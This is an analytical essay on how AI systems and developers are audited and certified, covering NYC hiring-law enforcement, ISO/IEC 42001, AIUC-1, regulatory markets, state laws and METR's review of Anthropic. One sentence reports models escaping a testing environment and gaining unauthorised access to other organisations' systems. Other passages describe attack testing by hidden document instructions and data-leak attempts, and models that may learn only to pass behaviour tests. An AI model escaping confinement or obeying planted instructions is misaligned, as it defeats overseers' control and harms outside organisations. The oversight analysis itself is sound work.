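In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Among 32 companies that the agency had checked, it had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although the 17 are unproven, the size of the gap suggests that the agency's checks were superficial. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement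 "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, which is the problem Wright and colleagues had identified.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the agency agreed to adopt most of them. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits of hiring tools and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better handling of complaints would help only applicants who already suspect something. To find employers that don't disclose their use of these tools, the agency would have to ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

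The agency is now better placed to do that. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the agency's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. However, more staff cannot close the gap in the law. An employer can still avoid the audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight, and an employer that publishes a terrible result can still keep the tool.

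## Commercial AI certificates and who checks the certifiers

New York employers buy audits because the law requires it, but many other companies pay for an AI certificate because customers ask for one before signing a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers individual AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file.

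### ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation that wants this certificate must set up a management system for AI. The organisation must decide who is responsible for AI, assess the risks to the business and to other people, train staff, review its own performance and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, and the organisation can leave out any control if it justifies the decision. Both makers and users of AI can apply.

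An organisation chooses and pays its certifier, whose auditors first read its documents, then return to interview staff and check records. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year. These yearly audits take two to five or more days, a third as long as the initial audit, and often examine only a sample of the controls.

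If the maker of the collapsed-lung tool applied for certification, an auditor would check that the company had a procedure for testing the tool and had followed it, but would not run the tool on any X-rays. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a company that measured a sensitivity of 70 percent and formally accepted it could get the same certificate as one that measured 95 percent. The applicant also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be a single product or office.

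Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned the certificate in January 2025. In July 2026, according to CFO Dive, it disclosed that some of its models had escaped a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This kind of audit can establish that a company has a procedure for such incidents, but it is not designed to predict them.

No complete public count of certificates exists. Holders include Amazon's cloud business and the accounting firm KPMG, and more certifiers are entering the market. The US accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that gained the same approval in May 2025. Another firm, Aprio, followed in July 2026, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

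### AIUC-1

AIUC started with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's controls and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document to see whether the agent obeys them, or by trying to make it leak data. An outside auditor reviews the rest of the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. Unlike an EU notified body, AIUC both advises the client and decides whether to certify it.

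| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | One AI agent |
| Method | Documents, interviews and records | Simulated attacks, plus a review of policies, code and logs |
| Frequency | Full audit every three years, shorter audits yearly | Audit every year, technical tests every quarter |
| Who does it | A certifier the organisation chooses | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor the client chooses does the rest |
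| Who pays | The organisation | The company seeking the certificate |
| Who approves the auditor | A national accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation | AIUC |

AIUC-1 gives a buyer more direct evidence about a product because testers have tried to make it fail. KPMG's certified agent, which interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise, went through more than 900 tests with no critical or major weaknesses found, CFO Dive reported. If those tests were a random sample of the agent's work, KPMG could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 interaction in 300 would go seriously wrong, which still allows up to 33 serious failures a month for an agent with 10,000 monthly interactions. But attackers keep trying until something works and then repeat it, so their interactions are not a random sample.

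The certificate also depends on what the vendor submits. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard does not define an "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the model version and the latest quarterly results. A public registry entry, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), names the standard and describes the checks but does not give the agent's scores.

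Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC has published neither a list price nor a rule for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Both omissions matter to buyers, although Mindgard sells AI security testing and so has an interest in persuading companies to test more often. Uptake is still small. KPMG (2026) lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified firms, and has joined the group of companies that helps shape the standard.

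### Insurance behind the certificate

AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents. It argues that an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. US fire insurers funded the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for much the same reason. AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The voice-software company ElevenLabs bought the first of these policies, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

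Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too, but this is only partly true. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that a partner insurer pays the claims while AIUC earns a commission, which may depend on the size of the claims. If an agent caused a $5 million loss, the partner would pay it and AIUC might lose some of its commission. Certified companies also don't have to buy the insurance, and if an uninsured company's agent fails, AIUC loses only reputation. Insurers also have little reason to worry about harm nobody can claim for, such as an unfair decision the victim never learns about.

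### The accountants' joint offering

In October 2026 AIUC gained a more established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA sets the criteria for SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls over customers' data. SOC 2 is voluntary, but it spread because large companies began to demand it from suppliers.

The AICPA and AIUC have partnered on an AI assurance certification, as Bramwell reported on 19 October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027 according to the AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy.

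In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, the institute argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI. Accountants do have licences to lose and independence rules to follow, but they would also gain a new line of business, and licences have not kept standards high everywhere. The same journal has carried warnings from accountants that high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC work threatens quality and objectivity. If AIUC continues to run the technical tests, the accountants' independence will not cover the part of the check that is hardest to fake.

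### Certifying results instead of procedures

In their July 2026 proposal, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certifiers should examine what AI does for people in actual use. The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of its authors is affiliated with the council, so the case for a new kind of certificate comes partly from an organisation that could gain if such certificates were adopted.

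The paper scores ten laws, standards and labels. ISO/IEC 42001 does well on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gets "none" for impact and for market signaling. None of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits anyone. The paper proposes tiered certification, as in LEED. A company could get the lowest tier with evidence it already has, such as test results and incident records, but would need stronger proof of benefit for the higher ones. An independent body would run the scheme, and people affected by the AI would help define what counts as a benefit.

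The paper's diagnosis is mostly right, although "none" for market signals seems harsh when companies issue press releases about their ISO certificates. Its answer to the feasibility problem is weaker. The lowest tier would look much like existing certificates, because it relies on test results and incident records, the kinds of evidence that the paper itself criticises for measuring outputs and harms. SOC 2, the paper's example of a successful voluntary scheme, also examines controls rather than benefits. Its history suggests that buyers can make a certificate nearly compulsory whether or not it measures results.

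How well a certifier could measure outcomes depends on the product. Measuring them would be fairly easy for a customer-service agent, because the company could randomly assign half its customers to the agent and half to human staff, then compare how many problems the agent and the staff each solved within a month.

A sepsis alert is much harder to test. Suppose 10 percent of sepsis patients die and the alert would reduce this to 9 percent. A randomised trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided 5 percent test, would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group. At the rate of cases in the 2021 Michigan study, a single hospital would take about nine years to enrol them, and by then the vendor would have replaced the software. Many hospitals could run the trial together, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial of 100,000 women, but few vendors would pay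 for a trial that large to get a certificate.

An employer that uses hiring software can see how well the people it hired perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have chosen it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more modest alternative, in which assessors interview everyone involved with a system and examine its data and results as well as the process that produced them. The researchers tried this on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing aid, and interviewed six experts about the method. They do not claim to have shown that good procedures cause good outcomes. Certifiers could reasonably demand randomised evidence now for products like the customer-service agent, and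 review both process and results for other products.

### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by examining their procedures and watching their auditors at work. One certifier, BSI, has accreditation for this standard from three national bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

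ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. ANAB, an accreditation body, accredited its first such certifier ten months before the final standard was published. Accreditation is generally optional, so an unaccredited company can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a buyer has to look for the accreditation body's mark to tell whether the certifier is accredited.

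The chain has two weaknesses. An accreditor that watches an audit sees the auditor on good behaviour, and it seldom repeats an audit to check the result. The client also pays the certifier that audits it, and the certifier pays the accreditor that oversees it.

AIUC-1's chain is shorter because no outside body accredits AIUC. AIUC approves the auditors itself, after a "witness audit" in which it can see how they work. Its auditors include Schellman, Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton, and Sensiba has provisional approval. Other bodies oversee several of these firms' other work.

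Credentials for individual auditors are another possible safeguard. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. Most agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, some legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about who should certify auditors, and some doubted that certification would make audits better. *Going pro?* recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, since someone who audits lending software may know little about medicine. It also defines a third party strictly, as a reviewer with no contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, the auditors who issue reports for both certificates are second parties.

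The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, of which independent firms made up a small part. The market contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. The government planned to bring together experts to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, as a step towards certifying professionals. It preferred to start with individuals because standards for certifying audits were still immature. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund.

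There has been little visible progress since then. The government has changed, and the government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer administration. No national register of qualified AI auditors seems to exist yet. Even with a good register, auditors would still depend on fees from the organisations they audit.

### Why it matters who pays

If a certifier earns $30,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years, failing the client puts $150,000 at risk. If the chance of anyone discovering a lenient audit is 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 million to make leniency unprofitable. If outsiders re-check one audit in five and always spot leniency, a penalty of just over $750,000 is enough. Damage to the certifier's reputation can supply some of this penalty, but only if someone discovers the leniency.

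Having buyers pay would remove this incentive, but once one buyer had paid for a report, others could read it for nothing, so each would wait for someone else to pay. Investors used to buy credit ratings by subscription. Around 1970, rating agencies began to charge the companies they rated instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share reports.

### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

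Certificates can also mislead buyers because of who applies for them. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, sold seals to websites that published a privacy policy and agreed to follow it. It relied heavily on the sites' own descriptions of themselves. A site whose policy allowed spam could send a lot of it and still qualify.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with those that didn't, in a sample of about half a million popular websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, as an independent measure of trustworthiness. SiteAdvisor's automated testers downloaded programs from each site to look for spyware, and gave each site a new email address to see how much spam arrived.

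By this measure, 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. This may be because only sites that collect personal data need a privacy seal, and their operators have more chances to misbehave. But Edelman still found a clear difference when he compared only complex commercial sites.

The better explanation is adverse selection, in which a product attracts the customers for whom it is least suitable. A seal does little for a famous retailer that people already trust, but it does a lot for an unknown site that plans to sell its users' addresses, and such a site will probably pass a lax check. For sites with its seal to be as trustworthy as the rest, TRUSTe would have had to reject about 55 percent of the untrustworthy sites it certified while keeping all the good ones. Edelman found that sites with BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat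 stricter rules, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against TRUSTe, alleging that it had promised to recheck sites every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement announced in 2014. Because the main charge was about breaking a promise, TRUSTe could have avoided it by promising less.

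### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have yearly environmental audits. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

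They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, 240 factories kept the old system. For the other 233, four things changed over two years:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, usually within a few weeks
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

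Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Audits showed 7 percent of factories breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from different incentives rather than from differences in skill or character.

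The factories' average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system, a modest reduction. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

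### What AI certifiers could copy

AI agents are in one respect easier to re-check than factories. A factory can burn cleaner fuel on the day of an inspection, but a certifier can keep a fixed copy of an agent and give it to a second tester, along with new attacks that the vendor has not seen. The second tester should run each attack many times, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. If an attack works one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90 percent of the time, but 30 attempts will miss it only about 4 percent of the time. AIUC could have a second tester re-check a random fifth of its certificates in this way and publish how often the two testers disagreed.

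It could also assign auditors instead of letting clients choose, and pay them from a common fund. Accreditation bodies could ask the same of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Documents and interviews are harder to re-check, though, because two competent auditors may read the same risk assessment differently. State agencies' repeat inspections of US hospitals suggest re-checking is still worth trying.

Gujarat's factories could not refuse the new system, but a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can drop a voluntary certificate or buy a different one. A certifier that became stricter on its own would risk losing clients to others. Large buyers or insurers could prevent this by accepting only certificates with assigned auditors and re-checks. A government that licenses verifiers could also require both as a condition of the licence.

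Researchers could use Edelman's method to help test whether AI certificates suffer from adverse selection, by attacking a large sample of certified and uncertified agents in the same way and comparing the failure rates. The known AIUC-1 clients so far are mostly established firms with reputations to lose, which is mildly encouraging. The risk will grow if buyers start to require the certificate, because weak vendors will then need it most and look for the easiest auditor.

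## Outside auditors for the largest AI developers

A company that chooses its own certifier can avoid a strict one, unless a government decides who may certify. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system, which they called regulatory markets. Governments would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure companies achieve them. Several US states have since passed laws that borrow parts of the idea. Outside evaluators have also started working inside the largest developers, under agreements with them.

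### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark thought that governments lacked the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and would be slow to update them, while companies that regulated themselves would be accountable to nobody. They proposed dividing the work between government and private regulators. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, for example by setting a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators decide how carmakers should meet that limit, and might test the software, monitor it on the road or impose technical rules. Every carmaker has to hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find methods that are cheap and effective. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

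Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would devise their own requirements, whereas Europe's notified bodies, the closest existing system, apply requirements that legislators wrote.

Fathom, which promotes private verification, calls the verifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under its scheme, no company would have to hire a verifier, but one that passed would be better protected if someone sued it.

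### Licensing, testing and revocation

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to write outside auditing of AI developers into law. The state attorney general would have licensed private verifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan explaining how it would assess serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how it would stay independent of the AI industry.

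Suppose a developer wanted a certificate for a new model. The verifier would try to get the model to help with a cyberattack, examine the developer's safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable under the verifier's own plan. It would have to keep monitoring the model, because developers change their models after release, and it could withdraw the certificate. The attorney general could revoke the verifier's licence if it ignored its plan, lost its independence, used methods that new technology had made obsolete, or certified a model that later caused significant harm.

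In return, a developer with a certificate would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, meaning it could win even if the facts alleged against it were true. Fathom has favoured a milder version, a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a verified company took proper care unless the claimant proves otherwise. If a hospital sued over a hack, it would have to show what the developer did wrong and why the verifier had missed it.

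### Leniency, capture and lawsuits

Verifiers may compete for clients by being less strict, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. Supporters of licensing reply that no verifier would risk its licence to please one client. If 20 companies each pay a verifier $1 million a year, leniency towards one protects $1 million but puts $20 million at risk. But only a handful of companies develop the largest models, so each verifier would have few clients. If three verifiers share six developers equally, each has two clients, and losing one halves its income.

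The reply also depends on the government noticing leniency. It could with self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier lets the chance rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99 percent under a strict verifier, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the verifier was strict. To supervise verifiers of rare and extreme risks, a government has to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to do without. Regulatory markets are better suited to frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

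Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used game theory in 2023 to model a market of private AI regulators. In their model, if the government paid regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies would adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators were checking, and the regulators would have little reason to develop better tests. Bova and his colleagues recommended paying regulators by default and withholding payment when one missed something it should have caught. The government would still need a way to discover these failures, such as repeating a sample of the tests.

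Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Verifiers need developers' cooperation to see anything important, and their staff may hope to work for a developer one day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend new ways of paying auditors and standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body would resemble the common pool in Gujarat.

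Legal protection is harder to defend. People harmed by a certified model would bear more of the cost, even if the verifier had done a poor job. The protection is also worth most to the companies that expect the most lawsuits, so it could attract the wrong applicants, as the TRUSTe seal did. Supporters answer that a voluntary scheme must offer companies something, and that people with good evidence can still rebut a presumption in court. But governments could offer other rewards. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of AI that governments buy, and settling which AI risks insurance covers. They would also give legal protection to auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided this leaves no gap in liability.

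### What legislators have passed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 had changed a good deal by then. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes the signed version as setting criteria for designating verification organisations, and mentions no defence against lawsuits. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

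| Text | Status | Main provisions on outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Criteria for designating verification organisations; a state agency convenes working groups to write standards |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | State registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029; from then on, only registered auditors may do audits needed to comply with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developers of frontier AI must have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
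| Virginia HB 797 | In force, as a study only | A legislative commission must report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for verifiers is feasible |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents; no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar duties to SB 53; no compulsory audit |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Proposed | Yearly outside audits of large developers |
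| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Proposed | A draft for comment, with no legal force |

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which Brundage and colleagues define as those no more than a year behind the best.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California's new laws as governing who may carry out an audit, and does not describe any new duty on developers to have one. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore slightly misleading. Illinois does require audits, so a developer could have to commission one there years before California decides what makes an auditor competent. The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year.

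Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission only to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a framework. The commission must consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the risks, what existing standards require and how much the scheme would cost. It has to study licensing only if it favours a framework. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, makes the law sound less cautious than it is by describing it as directing the commission to recommend legislation to license auditors.

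The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills, arguing that the state would be creating its own audit system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Large developers can afford audits more easily than start-ups can, so their support is only weak evidence that a law is well designed.

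During negotiations, legislators removed compulsory outside audits from both New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 before the governors signed them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that New York should require assessments first and set detailed criteria in later rules. It also proposes banning confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors that keep findings from the regulator.

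### The White House accord

The largest developers also promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

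The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors are supposed to check. This may not matter much if the auditors adapt their work later. A more serious problem is that the January standards cover the companies' controls but not the auditors' competence or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is fair. Accreditors at least watch some ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers at work.

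Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", so a developer could keep it by working with either. An auditor compares a company with a standard, while an evaluator may study a single question, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and need not give a verdict on the company.

### Four levels of assurance

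Brundage and colleagues set out what a thorough audit of a frontier developer would involve. (Their 48 authors include staff of METR, Fathom and AIUC, organisations with a stake in outside checking.) The auditor would verify the company's claims about safety and security and also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

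- people deliberately misusing the AI, for example for cyberattacks
- the AI behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or of users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it. A developer's own staff may be using an unreleased model to write code or run experiments, and a test of released products would miss that use.

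Two audits with the same scope can justify very different degrees of confidence, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Practical today? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes; the best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
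| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, procedures and risks, taking fewer things for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Like the implant maker PIP, a dishonest AI developer could deceive its auditors. It could show them a safer version of its model or incomplete records, and at the two lower levels an auditor might not find out. Researchers would have to develop ways to prove, for instance, that the model being tested is the one customers use. The paper calls on governments, philanthropists and developers to fund this work.

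The paper also recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire when any of them stops being true. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards in March and the developer replaced them in April, the March approval would no longer be valid. AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly address this problem, but a new version can still go untested for weeks between them.

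### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has carried out one of the deepest outside assessments so far. It asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI doing research. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to test each model before the next. Anthropic's safety policy also sets thresholds for such acceleration.

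According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected.

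Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

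That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, such as different ones about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Most of these fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The benchmark evidence therefore supports some acceleration much more firmly than it supports a doubling.

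METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, a company now improving at twice its old rate would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for it to run, and the result may be useless.

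### A public report and a private one

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from data in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

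In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

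This comparison is a good argument for outside access. Nothing in the public report was plainly false, but a reader without the private version could not have known how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

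Readers could therefore check some conclusions much better than others.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend in the scores, but not the scores of unreleased models |
| Overall, progress has roughly doubled | Only in part, because METR also relied on redacted evidence |
| AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration | METR's reasoning, but not all the evidence behind it |
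| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's public report could have been clearer | The public wording, but not the private report |

METR also had to rely on Anthropic for some information. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it did not run the benchmarks on them itself and might not have noticed a mistake in Anthropic's tests. The assessment went well beyond AAL-1 in the confidential information it used, but it covered only one question and could not have ruled out deception, though nobody has suggested that Anthropic deceived METR.

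Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

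Developers can protect secrets without leaving everything to one evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Anthropic's cooperation but supports a call for Congress to subpoena the full report. A second evaluator could also review the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. This would cost less than repeating the whole assessment and would catch errors of judgement, though not errors in Anthropic's data.

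### Can anyone audit these risks yet?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that "audit" is the right word. Cotra works for METR but was writing personally, six weeks before its report appeared. Financial auditors can check accounts because companies present them in a standard form and accountants agree on how to verify them. AI developers do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled method for measuring it. Companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. If evaluators judge such evidence in private, other researchers cannot criticise their methods, and better standards will take longer to develop.

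Some of the work is ordinary checking of whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether it followed its own policy, and whether its public report matches its private one. METR's comparison of the two August reports was one such check. An evaluator can also offer an informed opinion, but not an audit result, on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Access alone does not settle that question, which is also the theme of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Legislators who require annual audits should say whether they want factual checks or an opinion on risk.

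### Whose risks the auditors examine

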